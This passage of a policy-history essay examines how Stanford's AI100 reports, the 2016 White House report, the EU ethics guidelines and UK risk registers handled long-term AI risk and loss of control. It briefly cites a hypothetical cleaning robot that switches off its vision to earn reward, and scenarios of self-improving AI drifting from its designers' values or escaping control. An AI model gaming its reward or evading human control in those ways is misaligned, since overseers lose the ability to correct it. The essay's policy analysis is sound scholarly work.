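AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers eight areas of city life, from transport and healthcare to entertainment. The standing committee stated in the preface that military uses of AI were outside the report's scope, and added that it did not mean to "minimize the importance of careful monitoring" of AI in warfare. This is an exemplary way to limit a report's scope, because readers learn what the panel left out and why, and are unlikely to mistake the omission for a finding that military AI is safe.

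The panel handled superhuman AI differently. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought machines with their own lasting goals were unlikely "in the near future". Both judgments apply only to the near term, which fits a report about the years to 2030. But a few pages later, the panel went beyond the near term and wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

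The last three words of that sentence have no time limit. If somebody built superhuman robots in 2031, the statement about possibility would be false, even though the one about an imminent threat could still be true. To support the statement about possibility, the panel would have needed evidence about what machines can ever do, which a study of urban life over fifteen years was not designed to find.

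The panel based its argument on the AI of the time. Each system did one kind of task and took years of specialised work to build, and no existing approach amounted to a "general purpose" AI. Grosz and Stone later noted that driving a car and folding laundry required very different algorithms, though people assume that a machine that can do the first should also be able to do the second. They concluded that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". This was a reasonable case for not expecting general AI soon, but it did not show that nobody could ever build it. Perhaps the panel meant to deny only the films' literal scenario of a "race" of robots. If so, it was rejecting a weaker claim than that of the worried researchers, who were concerned about software that people could not control.

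The panel discussed the distant future of work despite its fifteen-year window. It wrote that a majority of citizens might eventually find their labour worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living, and it mentioned a guaranteed basic income as a possible response. It gave no date for this, but thought it "not too soon" for a public debate about sharing the wealth that AI produces. The panel spent several paragraphs on this long-run economic risk but only briefly dismissed the long-run risk of losing control. The window can't explain the difference, so the panel evidently found the economic risk more credible.

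Grosz and Stone openly acknowledged that the report, by design, largely set aside views its authors thought too hopeful or too gloomy, because they wanted a sober assessment from people central to the field. Every report has to leave out some weak arguments, but discounting a position for its pessimism is no substitute for examining the evidence, since a position can sound extreme and still be well supported.

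The panel also thought that fear of AI could do harm. If people approached AI mainly with suspicion, they might slow its development or drive it underground, which would impede work on making it safe. Misunderstanding "against a background of scare-mongering" could turn people against a technology that might benefit everyone. This argument resembles the protection of autonomy in Gieryn's third case, where scientists tried to prevent outside control of their research. The concern had some basis, since bad regulation can block useful products. But it gave the panel a motive to reassure people whether or not the long-term risk was real.

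### Replies to the Stanford panel

MIT Technology Review gathered reactions in an article that the website gotcha! reposted as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that AI was not an imminent threat. But he objected to the conclusion "that there is no long-term risk", which he thought the panel had implied by dismissing the people who raised long-term concerns. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to humanity's survival, called the claim that such robots were probably impossible "controversial". He said some AI researchers considered it too pessimistic about what the technology could achieve.

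Others were pleased. Etzioni, a member of the panel, told the magazine that "the fearmongering is not based on any data" and that the extreme positive hype was wrong too. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, welcomed a change from the "so-called experts of doom". Etzioni's claim about evidence can at least be answered, but Arkin's remark questions the critics' expertise, which is strange because one of them, Russell, co-wrote a leading textbook on AI. Russell continued the argument that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, written with Allan Dafoe.

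Journalists were sometimes more careful about the dates than the panel was. GeekWire told readers to put away their nightmares of a robot uprising "at least for the next 15 years".

For AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the standing committee broadened the second panel's study from North American cities to the whole world and set twelve questions that later panels could answer again. In its answer to one of them, *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), the panel wrote that the implications of "losing meaningful control" over AI systems become more concerning as the systems grow more capable and more embedded in society. It cited a progress report from the research centre Russell had launched in the same week as the 2016 report. But it devoted nearly all of its answer to "other important and subtler dangers at present", such as biased predictions in courts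 and hospitals.

The second panel still thought the field was far from fully general AI. It now listed loss of control among the real dangers, without mentioning films, but gave it only a couple of sentences.

The 2016 panel also expected new AI techniques to arrive gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps", which would make it easier for people to adapt. Stone and Horvitz later took jumps more seriously. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), a list of research priorities written with two colleagues, they urged scientists to study the causes of "sudden advances in AI capabilities".

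### The White House report

Six weeks after the Stanford report, the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Council coordinates science policy across the US government. One of its subcommittees wrote the report after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses.

The responses disagreed sharply about long-term risk, judging by the selection in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the safety of highly advanced AI. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". A group within the Association for Computing Machinery complained about "celebrity non-experts". AAAI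 reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but also called for urgent safety research and suggested that government consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions.

On the other side, Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on aligning AI with its users' values, so that scientists could start early instead of reacting "to serious problems after they occur". Manuel Beltran, a Boeing employee, warned that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Unlike the AAAI panel's split in 2009, this one did not neatly divide experts from lay people.

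The Council had no fixed forecasting horizon. In a cover letter, Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed human general intelligence within twenty years. The Council wrote that general AI was at least decades away and presented this as the consensus of private-sector experts.

The letter's own notes and citations made its forecast look less secure. It acknowledged that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and it cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Someone who held that view would hardly call general AI very unlikely by 2036. The Council considered such surveys highly uncertain, and it noted a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than "coin-flips". That finding is as much a reason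 to distrust the letter's twenty-year forecast as the researchers' estimates.

The Council's policy conclusion did not depend on when superintelligent AI might arrive. It judged that long-term concerns about such AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

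1. If the fears are justified, the government should now deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on more advanced AI and its challenges. This is the best way to build the capacity to handle larger risks later.
2. If the fears are not justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things, because the existing problems matter anyway and the research is prudent.
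3. So the government can choose its current policy without first deciding whether the fears are justified.

This argument is stronger than any in the two earlier reports. If one set of policies is best in both cases, it is best whatever the probability that the fears are justified. People who put that probability at 1% and people who put it at 60% can support the same budget without settling when general AI will arrive.

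Some good examples also support the first two steps. Speakers at one of the workshops discussed a 2016 paper about a hypothetical cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. That would be a nuisance in a household robot and could be disastrous in a system that controls something important. Research on how to prevent it would be useful in either case. Likewise, better computer security protects people from today's criminals and might also help contain a dangerous AI system.

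### Where the same-policy argument fails

The argument works for measures that are worth taking even if the fears are groundless. It also works for measures useful only against superintelligent AI, if the government can safely delay them until the danger is clearer. It fails for a measure that is useful only if the fears are justified and that must start early. Only a government that believed the fears would begin such a measure now, so its current policy would differ from that of a government that rejected them.

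An invented example shows how the case for waiting depends on the chance of a timely warning. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the fears are justified, in which case a measure costing 1 unit would prevent a loss of 100 units. Starting now has an expected net benefit of 5% × 100 − 1, or 4 units. A government that waits pays only if it sees clear signs of danger. If the danger is real, suppose there is a 90% chance that those signs appear early enough to act on. Waiting then has an expected net benefit of 5% × 90% × 99, or about 4.5 units, which is slightly better than starting now. If the chance of a timely warning is only 50%, waiting gives about 2.5 units, and the government should start at once. The two choices are equal when the chance is about 81%.

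Measures that take longer to put in place need earlier warning. Researchers told the Council that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to mature industrial use. If safety techniques took that long, and general AI could arrive just after the letter's twenty years, work on those techniques would have to start within about five years of the report.

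The Council partly addressed this difficulty by recommending that the government prioritize basic and long-term AI research and that AI professionals develop a mature field of safety engineering. Its argument is therefore more convincing for research than for slow changes in law or international agreements, which the government might need only if AI became extremely powerful. A treaty on superintelligent AI would probably take years to negotiate and would have little purpose if nobody could build such a system.

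The Council also asked its subcommittee to monitor AI progress and report to senior officials, especially on milestones that might show that general AI was approaching. Researchers had suggested several, such as a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person, or a program that could apply what it had learned from one task to quite different ones. Watching for milestones is a sensible response to bad long-range forecasts, because officials don't need to know in advance when general AI will arrive.

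But the system would help only if the milestones came early enough and officials could see them. The Council warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. Its recommendations on monitoring covered who should watch and report but not what the government should do when a milestone arrived, so officials could spend much of the warning time deciding how to respond. President Obama was more relaxed. In an interview with *Wired*, he recommended watching for signs of general intelligence and expected that later generations would "see it coming and figure it out", perhaps over three to five decades.

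The argument also doesn't show that two governments should spend the same amount, even if it shows that they should adopt the same kinds of policy. A government that took the danger seriously might want a hundred times as much safety research as one that funded it only as a precaution. And the Council's package included research into managing the challenges of more advanced AI, which people would have little reason to fund if they were certain that the fears were groundless. Long-term concerns had therefore already influenced its recommendations, even though the Council concluded that they should have little impact.

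### Responses to the White House report

MIRI called the result "very promising" despite the words "little impact". It was pleased that the administration had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended investing in research on longer-term challenges. Two years earlier, Horvitz had wanted loss of control on a university's research agenda. Now a government report gave the subject some official standing as a research topic, though not as a main reason for policy.

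Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the Council's remark that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought AI was better compared to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were underestimating AI and had done so to avoid alarming the public, though he offered no evidence.

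Hibbard's main complaint was that low expectations had led to weak policy. The Council recommended transparency for certain systems that state and local governments used with federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government to detect and analyse powerful systems much as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He expected objections that this would help malicious developers and weaken America's competitive position. Those harms would be hard to justify for a technology on the scale of the mobile phone, but they might well be acceptable if machines were going to surpass human intelligence and companies could use them to manipulate people, as Hibbard expected. The right policy on transparency in 2016 therefore depended on how powerful one thought AI would become, a question the Council had hoped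 to leave open.

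## The European Union's ethics guidelines, 2018–2019

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members, to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. Neither task limited how far ahead the group could look. The law firm Freshfields described the recommendations as advice to regulators on "mid- to long-term challenges", so the group was freer to look ahead than the 2016 Stanford panel, which had to stop at fifteen years. Even so, the first draft of the guidelines gave only about half a page to the dangers of much more advanced AI, and the final text cut this to a short paragraph with a sceptical footnote.

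### The draft and the final text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December for public comment. One section listed five "critical concerns". Four were about uses of AI that existed or were under development: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth was "Potential longer-term concerns". The group warned that its members had not agreed how worrying any of the five were, and added a separate notice calling the fifth "highly controversial".

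The group argued that current AI handles only narrow tasks and needs skilled people to specify its targets. It saw serious concerns over a longer period, though it called them "by their very nature speculative". Their probability might be very low, it said, but some of the harms could be very large. It concluded that a proper risk assessment should keep these concerns in view and that money should be spent on reducing the uncertainty.

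It gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI with subjective experience, might create large amounts of suffering in machines. The group noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had declared it as their goal.
- Artificial moral agents would reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which could make it hard to keep people responsible for what happened.
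- An artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improved itself without supervision might lose its designers' values along the way, even if they had built those values in carefully, because nothing guarantees that goals survive repeated redesign.

The group put the probability at perhaps "very low", but it also cited "black swans", rare events whose probability it said scientific methods cannot compute. A sceptic could object that the group had no basis for calling a probability low if nobody can compute it, and that the same reasoning could justify spending part of the research budget on almost any imagined disaster.

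The group received more than 500 comments, according to the page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The group kept the heading on longer-term concerns but rewrote the text under it.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the concerns | Can be "identified", though speculative | Can be "hypothesized" |
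| Examples | Three, in the main text | Five, in a footnote |
| Explanation of the examples | A footnote for each | None |
| Likelihood | Perhaps very low | Uncertain; "many others" find the examples unrealistic |
| Proposed response | Keep them in view and pay for research to reduce uncertainty | Take them into consideration and assess them regularly |
| Date | "Very distant future" | None |

The final footnote gives five examples: AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI", a term for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to the footnote, some people consider these long-term concerns, while many others believe they are "unrealistic". It also describes them in parentheses as "currently non-existent", which was true in 2019 but is no evidence about later years.

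The biggest loss from the draft was its explanation of how a self-improving system might drift away from its designers' values, which readers could follow and dispute at a particular step. The final text only names five hypothetical technologies and reports that many people don't believe in them.

Calling a scenario "unrealistic" also has a different effect from calling it "very low probability". The draft's case for research depended on multiplying a small chance by a very large harm, which can still give a large number. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. Someone who accepts that a scenario is unrealistic will probably leave it out of the calculation, without having to defend a probability of zero.

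### Metzinger's account

Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group. He spoke to the journalists Klöver and Fanta for *No red lines*, an article published in English on AlgorithmWatch's website. He conceded that the scenarios in the long-term section were very unlikely but thought the group should not ignore them.

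Others in the group thought the section went too far. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. They do not say who told them this, give either person's reasons or print a reply from either, so the claim should be treated as an account from inside the dispute, possibly from only one side. Klöver and Fanta also wrongly state that the long-term section "disappeared completely", and the translation of their article begins the footnote with "some of us", where the group's own English text has only "some".

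In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Floridi argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but "utterly implausible", and that worrying about them distracted rich societies from real evils. That view would be a coherent reason to want the passage removed, but he wrote the essay two years before the group existed, so it does not show what he argued in the group.

There were other respectable reasons for cutting the section. The guidelines were meant for organisations that build, sell or use AI, and a bank with a credit-scoring program can do nothing about conscious machines. Companies might also have thought a document unserious if it moved from facial recognition to machine suffering within two pages, which could have made it easier for them to ignore the parts that applied to them. But the group kept lethal autonomous weapons in the guidelines, and a bank can do nothing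 about those either. The guidelines were also meant for governments, which can fund research.

The group's process probably gave any determined minority considerable power. According to the timetable in slides by Metzinger (2019) for a European Parliament event on 19 March, public comments closed on 1 February, and the group then met twice in February to seek "consensus in principle" and once more in mid-March to finish. With 52 people seeking consensus in under seven weeks, a threat to leave could have worked much like a veto. Losing Dignum and Floridi would also have been awkward, since the draft took its five ethical principles from a paper that Floridi led and Dignum co-wrote.

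Metzinger criticised the guidelines in an opinion piece for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and wrote that they "ignore long-term risks". The last charge overstates the case, since the final text still included a request for regular assessments. He also called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but the best in the world on the subject.

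### The separate dispute over red lines

Metzinger's better-known complaint concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define some. They ran workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and automated identification by facial recognition. Industry members then pressed, according to Metzinger, to remove the term from the whole document, and they succeeded.

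The documents support part of this. Freshfields compared the December draft with an earlier version that had leaked. The leaked version had a section on red lines, which listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The corresponding section in the published draft covered "critical concerns", on which members had not agreed. So the heading had changed before the draft was published, well before the last meetings in the spring.

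The documents do not show who was responsible, and the evidence on that point comes from two participants, Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC. Pachl said that industry members had played down the risks, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

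Industry had enough members to influence the text. Metzinger counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He counted only four philosophers among them. Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations and counted 26 members on the industry side, half the total. Metzinger called the outcome "ethics washing", by which he meant holding ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

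The reporting on the two disputes does not show that industry was behind the cuts to the long-term risk section. The opponents of that section named in the reporting were two academics who work on ethics, and one of the two people who drew up the red lines worked for a company. Companies may have welcomed the cuts to the long-term section, but neither Metzinger nor Pachl is quoted as blaming them for it.

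The split among ethicists was an early sign of a wider one between AI ethics and AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a job in AI safety in 2022 believing the two terms meant more or less the same thing, but soon learned that the two communities "despise each other".

### Advice from outside the group

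The group had asked the public specifically about longer-term concerns. Avin and Belfield, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, did not mention the passage in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. One might have expected a strong answer from the centre, whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the group's 52 members, as the centre noted when the guidelines came out.

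They answered a different question, about how to make AI trustworthy. Most of their suggestions came from a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that looked five years ahead. They recommended mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, "red teams" of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and risk assessments before researchers publish sensitive results. They also proposed protection for whistleblowers and, in some circumstances, monitoring of the hardware, data and talent that go into AI. They warned against public debate about AI in terms of either a "robot apocalypse" or a utopia of automated plenty, and thought "dual-use" might be a more productive way to talk about it.

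This looks like the White House's argument of 2016 put into practice. Nearly everything on the list would be useful against ordinary criminals, and some of it, such as monitoring hardware, could also help with far more powerful systems. Specialists who wanted influence in Brussels could reasonably spend their few pages on measures that people could support without believing in superintelligence. As a result, however, those best placed to defend the long-term passage left the expert group's question about it unanswered. They were partly successful on robustness and safety, which they wanted to stand apart from the other requirements. The final text kept both but merged them into one requirement.

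Other critics had opposing concerns. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, complained that the draft's negative tone might put students off careers in AI, and said the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". It added that Europe would have little influence on global AI ethics unless it led in the technology. Christiane Woopen, who chaired the Commission's separate advisory group on ethics, wrote to the Commission's president that she feared an approach that treated mastery of technology as an end in itself (Research Professional News, 2019).

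The most direct defence of the long-term material came from Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology. He had commented on the draft in January and then worked with Metzinger on wording for the guidelines. The group adopted none of it, so he was not a neutral judge of the final text. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) quoted with approval Metzinger's judgement that the legal foundation was excellent but that the real substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

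### What a reader can learn from the footnote

No forecasting horizon prevented the group from discussing the machines of 2050 or 2100. The group used "long-term" as the name for a category of items that had little in common except that some members found them hard to believe. The draft's notice and the final footnote give no year, so a reader cannot tell whether "unrealistic" means impossible, which would justify dropping the subject for good, or only unlikely this century or too remote to bother with in 2019, which would not.

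The footnote is still better in some ways than leaving the risks out. If the group had deleted the passage, readers might have concluded that nobody had raised these risks, or that all 52 experts had dismissed them. From the footnote, readers learn that someone did raise them and that informed people disagreed. They also get five terms to look up, and they can see that experts writing at the Commission's request said such concerns at least deserve consideration.

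On the other hand, omitting the topic would have kept the word "unrealistic" out of the guidelines. The draft treated both sides evenly, stating that members had not agreed. The final text contrasts "some" with "many others", which most readers will take for a minority and a majority, but the words don't establish that. Among 52 people, they would fit a split of 5 to 47 or of 24 to 28. They would also fit 10 worried members, 12 dismissive ones and 30 with no firm opinion, which would give neither camp a majority. The footnote doesn't even specify that these people belonged to the group.

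Later events cannot prove the footnote wrong, because it describes what people believed in 2019. It would remain true even if somebody built a superintelligent machine the next day. Yet it affects readers much as a verdict would, without anyone having to take responsibility for it or supply evidence.

Grouping the five examples together makes the problem worse. Whether a machine can have feelings is a question about consciousness, on which, as the draft acknowledged, there is no widely accepted theory. But AI might transform the economy even if no machine ever feels anything, because that depends on what machines can do. A member who doubted only that machines could have feelings could have accepted the word "unrealistic", and a reader would then have assumed that the member doubted all five.

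The European Parliament had published the same disagreement a year earlier in a far more useful form. In March 2018, its committee on science and technology released *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, with four signed chapters by authors who disagreed, including Metzinger and Häggström. Another author, the computer scientist Peter Bentley, claimed to speak for the people who understand AI best because they build it. At the seminar behind the report, he had called it "entirely irrational to even conceive" that superhuman AI would emerge. He also argued that testing would hold back any rapid advance, because a system with 100 inputs that can each take ten values has 10^100 possible cases, more than anyone could ever check.

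Häggström called the chapter "abysmally bad" on his blog. He pointed out that all engineers, including the makers of word processors, rely on partial testing. He also noted that surveys showed AI experts were deeply divided on the risk, and that some leading ones, such as Stuart Russell, took it seriously. He doubted that building AI qualifies a person to predict its future, since nobody assumes that farmers are the best forecasters of agriculture. Bentley himself had written that predictions, even by world experts, are almost always completely wrong, which is hard to reconcile with his certainty about superintelligence.

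Häggström was rude about Bentley's argument, but anyone could compare it with the reply and decide which was better. A signed paragraph from each camp would have let readers do the same in 2019, and would have been shorter than the footnotes the group removed. The group did call for regular assessments of the long-term concerns, but did not say who would carry them out or when the first would happen.

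## Britain's risk register and the House of Lords inquiry, 2021–2024

British officials score national risks by the chance that each will happen within a fixed number of years, whereas the European expert group gave no dates when it called long-term concerns about AI "unrealistic". In 2021 a House of Lords committee told the government that its two-year window was too short. Officials lengthened the window for some risks and moved others, including AI, to a separate list without probabilities. In 2024 a second Lords committee used part of the scoring system in a report on large language models over the next three years.

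### How the register scores a risk

The UK government assesses the most serious risks to the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 it has published a public version, the National Risk Register. The *National Risk Register* (2023) covers 89 risks, from terrorist attacks to outbreaks of animal disease.

Officials begin by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which describes the worst plausible form it could take, excluding highly unlikely variations. They use the scenario to plan, not to predict, because a council that prepared only for the most likely flood would have too few boats for a bad one.

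Departments then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within the window. For accidents and natural hazards, the window is five years, and departments rely on data and modelling. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, it is two years, and analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

Finally, officials score the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results into a single figure. Both scales run from 1 to 5.

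| Score | Likelihood within the window | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The register includes risks even when their probability is low. Officials listed a major accident involving a large passenger vessel and a major outbreak of African horse sickness, although they put the chance of each below 0.2% over five years.

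The impact scale handles extreme harm less well, because its top band has no upper limit. The ceilings of the first four bands are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths, each five times the last. At that rate, the scale would need eleven bands to cover the death of everyone in Britain, about 69 million people. It has five, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people gets the same score for deaths as human extinction. Officials might not score an extinction scenario at all, since they would probably discount it as a highly unlikely variation.

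This design is sensible for the register's main readers, emergency planners, who need to know how many hospital beds or generators to find. Such preparations would not help against extinction. The design is a problem only when somebody uses the register to decide which dangers deserve a government's attention.

### The 2021 inquiry and the two-year window

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) came out of an inquiry that began during the first year of COVID-19. The committee was asked to consider "disruptive national hazards", with no limit on how far ahead it could look. It took oral evidence from 85 witnesses and used AI as one of its case studies. At the time, officials assessed every risk in the government's classified risk assessment over a two-year horizon.

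Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning unit, defended the two-year outlook. He said officials could give a more nuanced account of a risk over a short period, but were less certain which direction it would take over a longer one. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

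The critics had two complaints. The first was that a two-year window hides dangers that are unlikely to arrive soon. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, said the assessment missed long-term issues because it concentrated on what was immediately foreseeable. The second was about how fast a risk can go from unlikely to likely. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called this the "velocity of a risk" and thought officials should assess it too. A longer window helps with the first problem, but the second calls for more frequent updates, since even a ten-year forecast becomes outdated if the technology changes a month later.

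The committee accepted both complaints. It recommended a five-year window, with a new assessment every year and more frequent ones for fast-moving risks. It also recommended a fifteen-year assessment for risks that were chronic, unlikely, or among the most significant, and for those whose timing was hard to predict. AI could have qualified on several of these grounds.

The committee also found that probability estimates for some risks, especially malicious ones, could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An estimate of "somewhere between 0.4% and 4%" would span two of the register's bands, yet officials plot each risk as a point on a grid. The committee thought the grid might create "a false sense of confidence".

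COVID-19 made reform urgent, but it is poor evidence against short forecasting horizons. In the 2017 register, officials had looked five years ahead and scored both pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases 4 out of 5 for likelihood. The pandemic came within those five years, but they got the scenario wrong. They thought influenza might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, but expected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the committee that the government had paid "monomaniacal attention" to influenza.

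In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, and concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe one. The committee found that the government had still not acted on central lessons from the exercise when COVID-19 arrived. A longer forecasting window can put a danger on a list, but it does not ensure that officials imagine the danger correctly or prepare for it.

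In March 2022, the UK Government agreed in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* to assess risks over up to five years "where appropriate". It kept two years for malicious risks, arguing that uncertainty became "unacceptably high" beyond that point. It also promised a continuously updated assessment and a separate method for chronic risks, but not the fifteen-year assessments.

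Some members of the committee remained dissatisfied. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records a January 2023 debate in which the astronomer Lord Rees argued that likelihoods for the next two years were not enough when threats might be rising every year. His examples were two malicious threats, engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks, and he suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead. In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones named artificial general intelligence, alongside climate change, as a "generational" risk that officials had assessed inadequately.

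Rees and the government could both be right. A forecast of terrorism in year eight may be close to worthless, and year eight may also be more dangerous than year two. But a two-year score doesn't show that the risk may grow later. Officials could keep the score and add a judgement about the trend, such as "probably rising over the next decade". That would require much less knowledge than estimating a probability for year eight.

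The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, welcomed the move to five years for non-malicious risks. But the new rules created odd differences in how related AI risks were assessed. Officials would look two years ahead for a terrorist using an AI system to make a pathogen, but five years ahead for the same system failing and accidentally shutting down a power grid. They would assign no probability to the gradual growth in what such systems can do, which might make both events more likely.

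### How AI became a chronic risk

In the 2023 register, officials explained that they had removed chronic risks to make it more useful to emergency planners. They kept acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a wildfire. Their examples of chronic risks were climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, organised crime, and AI.

The 2023 National Risk Register described AI's implications as spanning both chronic and acute risks. But its examples in that passage were a rise in misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, neither of which would require an emergency response.

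The separate assessment appeared in July 2025 as the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, the first that British officials had designed for medium- and long-term risks. It covers 26 such risks, including the "use and capability" of AI. Officials did not score any of them, arguing that such risks are too systemic and enduring for the usual probabilistic methods to work well. Instead, they gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. They stressed that they were not trying to predict the future.

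The government now considered AI over the longer period that the 2021 committee wanted, but no longer gave it a score. Leaving AI unscored avoids false precision, which the committee had also complained about. It also prevents ministers from using the two documents to compare AI with a pandemic, or even with the 25 other chronic risks. The government has a ranking of dangers for the next five years and an unranked list for the period after that, so an official with a limited budget will find it easier to defend spending on the ranked dangers.

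The analysis includes instructions for organisations to run their own workshops, using scenarios set from one year to 20 or more years ahead. Officials warn that such discussions often become "overly utopian or dystopian" and that the real future will most likely be a mixture. They advise groups to begin by rejecting nothing as too improbable, but suggest asking about the upside or downside if a group drifts to either extreme. Asking that question is a good way to chair a meeting, but it favours moderate outcomes before anybody has looked at the evidence for an extreme one.

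Loss of control does not fit neatly into this scheme. It could happen gradually, as people hand over more decisions, or suddenly, in which case it would meet the government's definition of an acute risk. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science and technology department kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. His answer included no likelihood, impact or timeframe for them.

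Officials have therefore examined the risk elsewhere, and it is missing from the main register because it falls outside that register's scope, not because they dismissed it. But the main register is the one that councils, companies and emergency services use.

The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. In the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials count 95 risks, use the same two windows and again give AI as an example of a chronic risk. They use the shorter window for malicious threats because these can change much more quickly. They have added entries on digital failures and on attacks against data infrastructure, and note that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

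The two lists are now formally linked. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI contribute to it and make it worse. This works well for AI that helps a criminal hack a hospital, because the register already has an entry for cyber attacks on healthcare, but less well for an AI system that escapes human control, which is not obviously a worse version of any risk on the register. However, the government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of electricity, and those preparations would be of some use whatever the cause.

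### The 2024 report on large language models

The second Lords inquiry, by the Communications and Digital Committee, had a much narrower subject and a three-year window. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence, with the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as its adviser. It wanted to separate hype from reality but found little consistency in how others described AI risks, so it adopted the register's impact scale, though not its method for assessing likelihood. In a footnote, it mentioned the two- and five-year windows and acknowledged that AI might be both a chronic and an acute risk.

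The committee started with the harms it considered most immediate: cyber attacks, terrorism, sexual abuse imagery and disinformation. It expected their impact over three years to be minor to moderate, which on the register's scale means no more than 200 deaths. It thought language models would mostly make existing crimes easier. For example, the head of a company that tracks disinformation estimated that a private individual could now spend $1,000 to produce material comparable to that of Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election, which cost at least $10 million.

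Next came catastrophic risks, and the committee described three routes to a disaster in the register's top band:

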